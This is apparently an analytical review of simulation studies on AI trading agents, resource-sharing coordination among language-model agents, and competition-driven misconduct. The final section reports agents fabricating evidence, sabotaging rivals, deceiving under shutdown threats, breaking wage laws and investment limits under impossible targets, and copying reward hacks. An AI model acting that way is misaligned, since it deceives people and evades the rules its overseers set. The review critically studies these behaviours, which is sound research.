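Wang and Saxena point out that in a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents would be enough to cause a crash, equal to about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. This comparison makes a crash look easier than it probably is, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single share, while the average Robinhood agent account holds less than $2,000 in total. Matching the simulated agents' holdings would take about 27,000 accounts, with 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts, and all of them would have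 to own only that share.

By default, Robinhood asks owners to approve each trade, which would also spread sales over a longer time. Crashes in small, thinly traded shares look more plausible. The simulated market is like this, since selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. The 400 simulated agents hold as much as about 7,200 average Robinhood accounts. The FEET rush involved fewer accounts (1,544), but its market was tiny.

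### Kohli's case against blaming the models

Kohli (2026) argues in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that using models from more companies would not make markets safer, at least from falls in the whole market, although the evidence above suggests it would. The paper simulates AI agents that manage savings for large numbers of clients. The agents invest in 20 large US stocks and cash, and their trades add to price movements sampled from 33 years of real returns.

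Each agent judges which stocks look attractive, and its judgment depends partly on which company's model it uses. It also runs an automatic safety check every day. Half of the agents reduce their stock holdings when the market becomes too volatile. Three in ten halve their holdings once the client has lost more than 15%, and some of these may also follow the volatility rule. Financial firms already use rules like these, and they make sense for each client.

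Kohli measures the damage as a five-day fall so large that the agents' own trading causes a bigger one only 1% of the time. That fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Agents that check and trade continuously caused about one and a half to two times as much damage as a traditional automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client once a month. This ratio is imprecise, and at a 5% share it was 1.82, give or take 0.79.

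The number of model companies made almost no difference to the market-wide loss. Kohli's agents are so alike that their views amount to those of only about two independent investors, but moving all of them to a single company's model did not raise the loss. When agents traded more boldly on their views, the loss was smaller with one company (1.44%) than with fully independent views (2.05%).

According to Kohli, agents' views on stocks mostly move money from one stock to another. If every agent prefers Ford to Pfizer, they all sell Pfizer and buy Ford, which may distort both prices but leaves the overall market roughly where it was. The whole market falls when agents move from stocks into cash at the same time, which the safety rules make them do. All the agents measure volatility the same way, so many reach their limits within days of each other.

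Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the fast crash of 2020, the agents deepened a 39.7% fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In the long decline of 2008, they made the fall slightly smaller, because they had sold early and started buying back before the decline ended.

Concentration did matter when a fault affected only one company's model. Kohli fed agents a false, pessimistic signal for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when the signal reached only users of the largest consumer model, about 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it reached only users of one of ten equally large companies. But when it reached every company's model, the market fell by similar amounts, 1.22% with today's market shares and 1.28% with ten equal companies.

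*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts from an example of that kind of failure, in which a hidden instruction or corrupted data feed makes trading agents that share a model all sell. Adding more agents on the same model only makes the attack more rewarding for the attacker, so the paper recommends using different models, among other measures. Kohli's figures support that recommendation if the attack works on one company's model, but they give little reason to expect protection from an attack that works on every company's model.

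Kohli also writes that model diversity reduces crowding in individual stocks, but the paper's results don't show this. Spreading agents across ten equal AI companies changed the largest moves in single stocks by between −3% and +1%, which is within the margin of error. Tailoring views more closely to each client reduced the moves between stocks by 10% to 15%, so similar views probably contribute to crowding. But in the paper's setup, having more companies doesn't necessarily make agents' views much less similar, because much of what the agents believe is common to all the companies' models.

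### Which assumptions produce each answer

| | Ross and colleagues | Wang and Saxena | Kohli |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents can hold | One asset and cash | One share and cash | 20 stocks and cash |
| Period | 100 rounds | One hour | Years, in daily steps |
| How agents decide | Live LLMs | Mostly from measured LLM answers | Fixed rules |
| Why they sell together | False comments | A headline or a falling price | Volatility and past losses |
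| Effect of selling twice as much at once | Twice the price change | At least twice | About 1.4 times |

In a market with a single asset, agents that turn pessimistic can only move into cash, so when they share that view they all sell. Kohli's agents can buy 19 other stocks instead. Which model fits better depends on the news. A false report about one company should affect its stock as in Wang and Saxena's market, but would probably leave the index almost unchanged. A false report about a war or a banking crisis could make agents sell everything, and in Kohli's own test with a false signal, the whole market falls when they do.

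The two market models also differ in what triggers an agent to cut its losses. Kohli gives agents the same mix of safety rules whichever company's language model they use, so changing the number of companies can change how agents assess each stock, but not when they move to cash. Kohli's finding that concentration doesn't raise market-wide losses follows partly from this choice. In Wang and Saxena's market, the language model decides when to sell, so DeepSeek agents deepen a crash while Luna agents don't.

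Even there, the number of models matters less than which models they are. When Wang and Saxena mixed all three in equal parts, 400 agents deepened the 9.2% fall to 12.8%. The three single-model results average 12.4%, so the mixture did about as well as its average member. Mixing therefore protects against choosing the worst model, but it also gives up the benefit of choosing the best one. A market with only Luna agents is as concentrated as possible, yet its agents add nothing to the fall.

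The DXAP agents' leverage depended largely on their owners' settings, which offers some support for Kohli's emphasis on rules outside the model. But most of the agents ran models from one family, so the data can't show how much difference another model would have made.

A further difference is how strongly each fall leads to more selling. Kohli gives a formula for the simplest case, in which price changes are proportional to sales:

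total fall = first fall / (1 − κ).

Here κ is the further fall that each 1% fall causes through automatic selling. If κ is 0.5, a 4% fall leads to another 2%, then 1%, and so on, for a total of 8%. If κ reaches 1, the selling never dies out. If we apply this loosely to Wang and Saxena's market, where the fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%, κ is about 0.47. Kohli's estimate reached only 0.06, even in a version where price changes were proportional and every agent followed the safety rules.

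In Kohli's main version, the price change grows with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much only doubles the price change. Studies of large orders support this pattern, which keeps a chain of sales from growing out of control. When price changes were instead proportional to the amount sold, and safety rules were universal, raising the agents' share of the market from 5% to 20% increased the loss from 3.1% to 10.5%. The square-root pattern also explains why shared views seemed to reduce market-wide losses. With proportional price changes, the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero, but losses still didn't rise with concentration.

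Kohli's model moves in steps of one day, so a crash that begins and ends within an hour, like the one in 2010, would hardly appear in it. Wang and Saxena's market lasts only an hour, so it can't contain the slow build-up of leverage and similar holdings that came before August 2007. Both papers may be right, each about a different kind of crash.

### Data that could settle the question

Kohli notes that data on AI agents' trading don't yet exist at scale. Kirilenko and colleagues could work out who bought and sold in 2010 because the exchange recorded the account on each side of every trade, the time to the nearest second, and which side had accepted the other's offer. For AI agents, investigators would need the same records, and would also need to know which model and version each account used, what news the agent had read, which automatic rules applied to it, and whether a person had approved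 the order.

With those records, they could compare accounts on a day when prices fell sharply. If Kohli is right, accounts with the same safety rules should sell together even when they run different models. If the language model determines when accounts sell, those with the same model should sell together even when their rules differ. The comparison should cover accounts with similar holdings, because people who choose the same model may also choose the same shares.

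Model updates would be a cleaner test. When a company replaces its model, all the agents that use it change on the same day, while their owners' rules and holdings stay the same. If those agents then start selling at different times than before, and agents that use other companies' models don't, the new model is the likely cause.

Researchers would also have to measure how strongly real buyers respond to mispricing. Wang and Saxena set their simulated value traders to buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of mispricing. When they doubled that rate, the false headline no longer caused any crashes with 200 agents, but it still caused one every time with 400.

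## Are smarter agents better at sharing a scarce resource?

Outside finance, AI agents may have to share charging points, servers, radio bandwidth or road junctions, where a rush delays everyone. An agent has to guess how many others will want the resource at the same moment, and it does best when most of the others choose differently.

### The El Farol problem

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) poses a well-known puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Suppose 100 people want to go on Thursday, but the bar is only pleasant if no more than 60 come. They all decide at once, without talking, and know only how many came in earlier weeks. If they all use the same forecasting method, all 100 go when it predicts a quiet night, and nobody goes when it predicts a crowd. The forecast is wrong in both cases, as it would be with any method that gives everyone the same firm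 answer.

Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced this in 1997 to the minority game, in which players choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. Players who learn from past rounds can beat players who choose at random, but a longer memory doesn't always help. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, they do so when

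2^(M+1) ≈ N × S,

where N is the number of players, M is how many past rounds they remember and S is how many rules each can choose from. The left side is roughly the number of truly different rules, and the right side is the number of rules the players hold. If they hold far more rules than there are different ones, many players follow the same rule and herd. With 100 players and two rules each, the best memory is six or seven rounds.

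People are often good at sharing a scarce resource. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which people decided whether to enter a market with limited room. The number who entered settled near the market's capacity, even though individual choices stayed hard to predict.

### What herding costs

Suppose 100 agents each request a resource half the time, so average demand is 50. If they decide independently, the variance of demand is 100 × ½ × ½ = 25, and the standard deviation is 5. If they all move together, demand is either 0 or 100, and the standard deviation is 50. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the formula for cases in between:

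variance of demand = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here p is the probability that an agent makes a request, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' requests. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 5 to 16.5.

If the resource can serve 60 agents, the independent agents overload it in about 2% of rounds, while the herd overloads it half the time and leaves it idle the other half. If the resource can serve only 40, the independent agents overload it 97% of the time, while the herd still overloads it half the time. A low overload rate therefore doesn't prove that agents are coordinating well. When average demand exceeds capacity, the agents need to make fewer requests, and larger swings in demand reduce the number of overloads.

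### Seven small models

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. The agents used old and very small language models, such as GPT-2, which could run in a car or on a medical device without an internet connection.

Each model used the number of agents that had made requests in recent rounds to predict the next number. Outside software converted this prediction into the probability that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent also had a disposition between 0 and 1. At 1, it made a request with the predicted probability, at 0 it held back with that probability, and at 0.5 it flipped a fair coin. Agents that made a request won the round if demand stayed within capacity, and agents that held back won if it didn't.

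Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Disposition | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | Fixed | No |
| 2 | Identical | Adapts to results | No |
| 3 | Different | Fixed | No |
| 4 | Different | Adapts to results | No |
| 5 | Different | Adapts to results | Yes |

When the resource could serve fewer than half the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When it could serve more than half, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overloads at the highest capacities. The curves for all five levels crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents.

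At level 5, the agents usually split into three that followed their forecasts, three that did the opposite, and one on its own. In a version with 15 agents, grouping reduced overloads by 12 percentage points when the resource could serve six agents, but increased them by 9 points when it could serve ten. In the most extreme case, with seven agents and a capacity of one, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, while the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds.

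### Coins produce the same crossover

Johnson concludes that sophistication hurts when resources are scarce. But level 1, which does best under scarcity, is a calculation with no working language model. Each agent makes a request with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. The agents at levels 3 to 5 don't have either number, although the outside software uses the capacity to interpret their forecasts.

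To see how much this matters, we can compare level 1 with seven fair coins that ignore capacity altogether. The binomial formula gives these overload rates:

| Capacity | Coins set to C/N (level 1) | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse than level 1 at low capacities and better at high ones, with the crossover near a capacity of half the number of agents, as in Johnson's experiment. At a capacity of one, the coins overload the system 94% of the time, close to the 91.5% for the most sophisticated agents. The rates are similar because the agents' starting dispositions average 0.5. If their models all make the same forecast, the expected number of requests is 3.5, whatever the forecast is, which is the same as for the coins.

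The crossover may therefore mostly show the value of knowing the capacity. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging points to install the same cheap software in every car. That advice would work as calculated only if the software knew both numbers, and a more capable agent that knew them could also choose at random with the same odds.

The 84% win rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because holding back during an overload counts as a win. The system stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so an agent that never made a request would have won the other 91.5%. At least nine in ten of the successful agents' wins came from holding back, which for a car means not charging.

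Johnson programmed a rule that draws agents with similar dispositions together, so the groups aren't evidence that language models form factions on their own. Johnson argues that small groups reduce overloads under scarcity by limiting swings in demand. But if average demand is around 3.5 and the resource can serve only two, smaller swings make overloads more frequent. If grouping instead made demand swing more than at level 4, that would explain why it helped when capacity was low and hurt when capacity was high.

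### Larger commercial models

Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with commercial models and told the agents both the capacity and the number of players, which makes the coin a much fairer comparison. With four agents and a capacity of two, the large models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies and the 31.25% expected if each agent had flipped a coin.

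The comparison between large and small models is weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs may also have differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in the method of adding randomness, and they give no margins of error. Personality had a large effect. In games with three large-model agents and a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded the system 25% of the time and optimistic ones 89%.

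The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With four agents and a capacity of two, an overload takes at least three requests, so the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But the paper places 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent, large-model runs in a category of 42 agents that contributed to an overload in an average of 21% of rounds. The category's average would be higher than 21% even if the other 23 agents never contributed to an overload. Either the figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

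### The effect of reasoning

Switching a model's reasoning on or off is a cleaner test because everything else can stay the same. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. If every agent chose by coin flip, trips would average 60.8 minutes.

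When agents running GPT-5.4 mini were told which road had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When they were also warned that many drivers would probably switch to that road, about 96% of them took the other one, and trips averaged 95 minutes. Any one of the agents on the crowded road could have saved over an hour by switching.

Reasoning cut this model's average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75, but it seems to have hurt the newer GPT-6 Luna. Luna's agents got stuck on one road in all ten runs with its default reasoning, and never without it. With reasoning, their trips averaged about 90 minutes even when there was no warning. The agents usually explained that other drivers would switch roads, so each tried to outguess the others and they all reached the same answer.

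Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes with the same warning. Some consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested stronger models. Nine agents each had one job to run on either of two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. All the agents saw a record showing that the larger server was working again after a failure. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both using reasoning, sent every valid request to that server, so only six jobs finished. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with 74% probability, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished.

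The researchers then gave each Sol agent a different random number without saying what it was for. Agents with high numbers often chose the smaller server, and completed jobs rose to 7.25. When all nine agents in a group got the same number, they completed only 5.12 jobs on average. Sol agents could evidently divide up the work only when something distinguished one copy from another. More capable models are not always better at this, since the lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also used the numbers well, while Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored them.

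More capable models tend to make more similar errors, but these agents interfered with one another even though they read the evidence correctly. Seeing more of what others do may not help either. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) found that ten copies of a small model tended to do worse in an El Farol game when they could observe more of one another's past choices.

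Stronger models have done better in pairs. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two copies of a model in single-round games without communication. It compared their results with a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash beat this benchmark in nearly all the games. Several smaller open-weight models came close to the worst possible result when the two copies needed to choose differently. The study queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so if the prompts showed those labels, a capable model could have used them much as Sol used its numbers. Larger open-weight models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The two strongest models never played in larger teams.

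### When taking more always pays

In the El Farol problem, an agent that foresees a crowd has no reason to join it. In a social dilemma, by contrast, each agent gains by taking more or contributing less, but everyone is worse off if they all do it. In a simple public goods game, for example, each player can keep $1 or put it into a pot, which the game doubles and splits equally. If everyone contributes, each gets $2. But a player who contributes gets back only 50 cents from their own dollar in a group of four, and about 3 cents in a group of 64.

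*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this game and two others. In one, players avert a disaster if at least half of them contribute. In the other, they harvest a stock that regrows, like a forest. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies that were either selfish or good for the group, and then turn them into programs. This let the researchers simulate groups of up to 256 agents without calling a model for every move.

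They also simulated 512 users who could copy the choices of users whose agents earned more. The table shows the group's total payoff after 2,000 rounds of copying, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| Group size | Public goods | Averting a disaster | Shared stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents. Much of this comes from users, who keep switching to whatever earns more. The study compares three small models at low reasoning effort, so it can't show whether smarter models would do better. The models' strategies differed, but no model was best throughout. Gemini's selfish strategies still cooperated fairly often in the public goods game, but in groups of 64 sharing a stock, even its group-minded strategies earned only half the possible payoff.

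Other studies disagree about whether more capable agents share better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models free-rode more and contributed less to a public good than ordinary language models. But in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), five further models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, preserved a shared resource in every run when all agents had equal power. In that study, models that reasoned more accurately did not consistently make the resource last longer.

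### When agents can all make the same choice

Similar reasoning is less of a problem when the best outcome has every agent doing the same thing. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested Gemini Pro in two games of this kind. In the first, agents bid for network capacity. Each pays its bid and gets a share of the capacity in proportion to it. If two agents both value the whole network at $2, an agent that bids x against a rival's y earns

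2x / (x + y) − x.

When each agent maximises its own profit for one round, both bid $0.50. Each gets half the network, worth $1, and keeps $0.50 after paying its bid. If both bid $0.10, they still get half each but keep $0.90. But either agent could then keep about $1.21 by raising its bid to $0.35, if the other stayed at $0.10.

Yao and colleagues told some agents to think only about the current round, and those agents settled on the $0.50 bids. Agents with a goal over ten rounds and advice on cooperating lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result. The advice told them to aim for low bids, signal their intentions and punish rivals who took advantage, so the result shows that the model could carry out a cooperative plan, but not that it would have come up with one. Without such advice, agents changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first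 moves.

The second game was Cournot competition, in which agents choose quantities. Two agents began at the Nash equilibrium of 5 units each, earning 25 apiece. By the fifth round, both had cut back to 3.75 units, which raised their earnings to about 28. (When the agents are firms selling goods, customers pay for this restraint through higher prices.)

Cooperation weakened towards the end of the game, when agents had less to gain from future cooperation, and it broke down when one agent valued the resource much more than the other. It also failed in larger groups when agents saw only the total of everyone's choices. They could work out their own payoffs from that total, but they behaved erratically without knowing who had done what. Agents sharing a real network may often see only the total.

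## Does competition push AI agents to deceive and break rules?

AI agents can compete within the rules, for example by outbidding a rival for network capacity. They can also get ahead by lying to customers, sabotaging a rival's work or cheating on a test. Several recent papers link such misconduct to competition.

"Competition" can mean at least four different pressures on an AI agent. Developers may have trained the agent on whatever wins. Its reward may depend on beating a rival. It may face financial stress, such as elimination if it misses a target. Or it may have seen other agents cheat and still get their work accepted. Only the second requires a rival. The remedy depends on the pressure, because changing how a company trains its agents won't help if the problem is the targets it sets them.

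### Training on whatever wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win customers, votes and attention. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each time, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In another version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

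GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Type of harm | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
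| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%. That is an increase from about 9 messages in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be due to chance. Its social media disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from 17 messages to 49, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. The paper's margins of error measure variation between repeated checks by GPT-4o, not between repeated training runs.

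Some harms became less common. For example, Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the simulated audience liked its posts more. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation rose again on average, as did populist rhetoric, which the paper also counts as a harm. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Across the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, harm increased in 18 with the first audience and 13 with the second.

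Harmful behavior didn't always come with more success either. When Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, its sales pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.08% of the time. The paper's abstract makes the link look stronger than it is by pairing a 4.9% gain in vote share, which came from Llama, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, which both came from Qwen.

The experiment also can't show that rivalry caused the harm. The audience chose between two drafts by the same model, so the training rewarded the more appealing draft. A company with no competitors could train its model the same way. To isolate the effect of rivalry, the researchers would have needed to train another copy of each model on ratings of single messages and check whether that copy was more honest.

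### Persuasion without a rival

Dishonesty can rise just as clearly without a rival. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. The prosecutor has three turns to convince a juror, played by another model, and may use only a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented facts easier to spot. Its reward is almost entirely the change in the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

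When they faced a skeptical juror, the models made up about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. One of the models was Qwen3-8B, which El and Zou also used. It became far more persuasive, raising the skeptical juror's estimate by an average of 86 percentage points after training, up from 37 before.

The models didn't have to lie to earn this reward. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's view, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. Some fabrications may not have been deliberate. When the researchers asked the models about their own invented claims, the models accepted some as true, and training made them worse at spotting the inventions. The true number could be higher, because the model that played the juror also counted the fabrications and may have missed some that had convinced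 it.

So training a model to persuade an audience can be enough to make it less honest. Rivalry might make this worse, but we can't tell by comparing these two experiments, because they differ in their tasks, training methods and measures of harm.

### Pay that depends on beating a rival

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested rivalry more directly. Two copies of a model worked side by side on separate assignments, and Kanchi recorded whether either interfered with the other's work. The independent reward depended only on an agent's own score. The competitive reward depended on the gap between the two scores, so an agent could increase its reward by lowering its rival's score as well as by raising its own.

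With the independent reward, none of the three models interfered in any of its 52 trials. With the competitive reward, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 20 of 52, GLM-5 in 6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in 3. Only the reward differed between these trials, so it caused the increase for Sonnet 4.5, but the increases for the other two models could be due to chance. The effect also depended on other features of the test, and in some conditions no agent interfered under either reward. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 trials of a version in which older models usually did.

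An agent with the independent reward had nothing to gain by interfering, so the zeros aren't surprising. The experiment shows that at least one model will harm a rival when doing so increases its reward. It doesn't show whether the same model would have broken a rule just as readily for an equal reward if no rival were harmed.

Few owners will pay their agents by a formula like Kanchi's, but ordinary profit can create the same incentive. In the $10 example, two traders earn about $11.11 each. If one could stop the other from trading, it would earn $25. With nine traders, removing one would raise each remaining trader's profit only from $1 to about $1.23. The incentive to sabotage a particular rival is therefore strongest when there are few rivals.

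Just telling an agent that it can win or lose seems to have less effect. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested older models such as GPT-4o and found that defining what counted as losing a game did not make them deceive, but threatening to shut them down made some of them do so.

Agents do deceive rivals in simulations of ordinary business. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents, usually four, run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent one another, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate prices, and false claims were the most common. The instructions told agents to run their businesses profitably and neither encouraged nor forbade deception. More successful models were no more likely to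 send such emails than less successful ones.

But the study didn't measure how honest the same agents would have been without competitors. Language models also make false statements when they have nothing to gain, so we can't tell how much of the 12.6% is due to rivalry.

### The threat of elimination

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studies financial stress on a simulated social media site. In each round, an agent reads about a real event, picks a meme and chooses a community to post it in. Popular posts earn points called karma. Some memes are harmful, for instance because they contain slurs or present invented claims as fact, and the prompt includes a warning that the site may remove them.

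The researchers first tested ten models one at a time. In the high-pressure version, an agent had to reach 50,000 karma or leave the simulation. The researchers also told the agent that it had been falling short for several rounds and was to blame. The average share of harmful picks rose from 43% to 58%, and it rose for every model. Under pressure, nine of the ten models also mentioned harm or risk less often when they picked harmful memes, although the researchers measured this only by searching for words such as "offensive" and "risky".

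Even without the threat, the agents made harmful picks at a rate of 43%, about three quarters of the rate under pressure. Most of the harmful picks therefore probably had little to do with financial stress.

To find out which part of the pressure mattered, the researchers changed one part at a time for three models:

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful picks (percentage points) | 95% range |
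|---|---|---|
| Order to maximize karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Higher karma target without elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Elimination rule in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect, though its range nearly includes zero. The other ranges are too wide to rule out a moderate effect. In a separate test with the same three models, the higher target alone added 9.3 points and the elimination rule added another 20, so the size of each effect is very uncertain.

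In another of the paper's tests, a model advised a client under the same pressure instead of investing for itself, and it chose harmful memes more often, by 9 points on average. This suggests that the agents investing for themselves weren't fighting for survival. Perhaps the models associate desperate situations with risky choices, whoever is in trouble.

The researchers set the rewards and penalties so that the best harmful meme for an event would earn about half as much on average as the best harmless one, but the agents didn't know the exact payoffs. Lowering the chance of removal from 30% to 20% increased harmful picks under pressure by 8 to 17 points in four models, but raising it to 50% didn't reduce them.

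Sakib and colleagues then entered all ten models in a tournament in which each agent could see its rivals' karma. Agents that posted to the same community in the same round earned less. On average, 46% of the agents' picks were harmful, compared with 43% for lone agents without pressure and 58% for lone agents under pressure. Six models picked harmful memes more often than they had alone without pressure, and four less often. These results give little sign that seeing rivals' karma pushed the agents toward harmful memes, though the tournament also differed from the earlier test in other ways.

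The three agents with the lowest rates of harmful picks took the top three places, and the two with the highest rates came last. This doesn't mean that ethical agents win in general, because the rules made harmful memes a poor investment, and the models that avoided them may also have been better at choosing among the harmless ones.

Falling behind made no apparent difference either. Agents picked harmful memes 37.2% of the time when their karma was above the median and 37.8% when it was below. Both figures are below the overall average of 46%, so they may cover only some of the agents or rounds.

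### Targets that no honest agent could meet

The clearest evidence on financial stress comes from agents whose targets became impossible to meet. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), eight models made decisions for simulated businesses over 30 periods. Each agent's target became harder every ten periods, while a control version of the agent kept its original target.

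In one business, the agent sets wages and tries to keep labor costs down. The legal minimum wage is 2,320 yuan, but in the last ten periods the cost target was 2,200 yuan, so an agent could meet it only by breaking the law. Five of the eight models then paid less than the minimum in 47% to 100% of their decisions. The other three, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5, never did.

In another business, the agent manages investments and must not put more than a set share of the money into one risky asset. All eight models respected the limit for the first ten periods. Once they could no longer reach the return target within the limit, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. A model that keeps one rule under pressure may still break another. GPT-5.4 had never paid an illegal wage, but it broke the investment limit every time it acted.

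The control agents never broke either rule, so the harder targets caused the violations. But in a third business, an online platform, harder targets made almost no difference.

Ling and colleagues also gave the models single decisions with no history. When a user asked for a trade that would break the investment limit, all eight models refused. When the agents had only a return target to meet, two of the models broke the limit more than 90% of the time. A safety test that checks only whether an agent refuses improper requests would have missed these violations.

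Competition can make a fixed target impossible to meet. In the $10 example, a lone trader earns $25. Suppose its owner sets a modest profit target of $10. A second trader would cut its profit to $11.11 and a third to $6.25, so the agent could no longer meet the target honestly. The agents in Ling and colleagues' experiment had no rivals, but the results suggest that some models would break rules in this position.

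The evidence from agents that do have rivals is weaker. In the vending-machine simulation, Li and colleagues found that the odds of an agent sending an improper email were 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. An agent whose emails were otherwise improper 12% of the time would send improper ones about 18% of the time when short of stock. The researchers didn't control which agents ran short, so something else, such as a failed deal, could explain both the shortage and the emails.

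### Seeing others get away with it

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is judged. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how it spreads. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade cheating to pass a test and told the agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

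When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The size of the effect depends on the model and on what else agents know. When Vaid raised the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to one, GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Luna's 44% with no accepted cheats is far above 4%, probably because the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That statement alone led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their instructions omitted it and their record was empty.

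Agents may treat the acceptance of a teammate's cheat as permission to copy it. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But the cheat also shows an agent how to pass the faulty test, which could explain why so many agents still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

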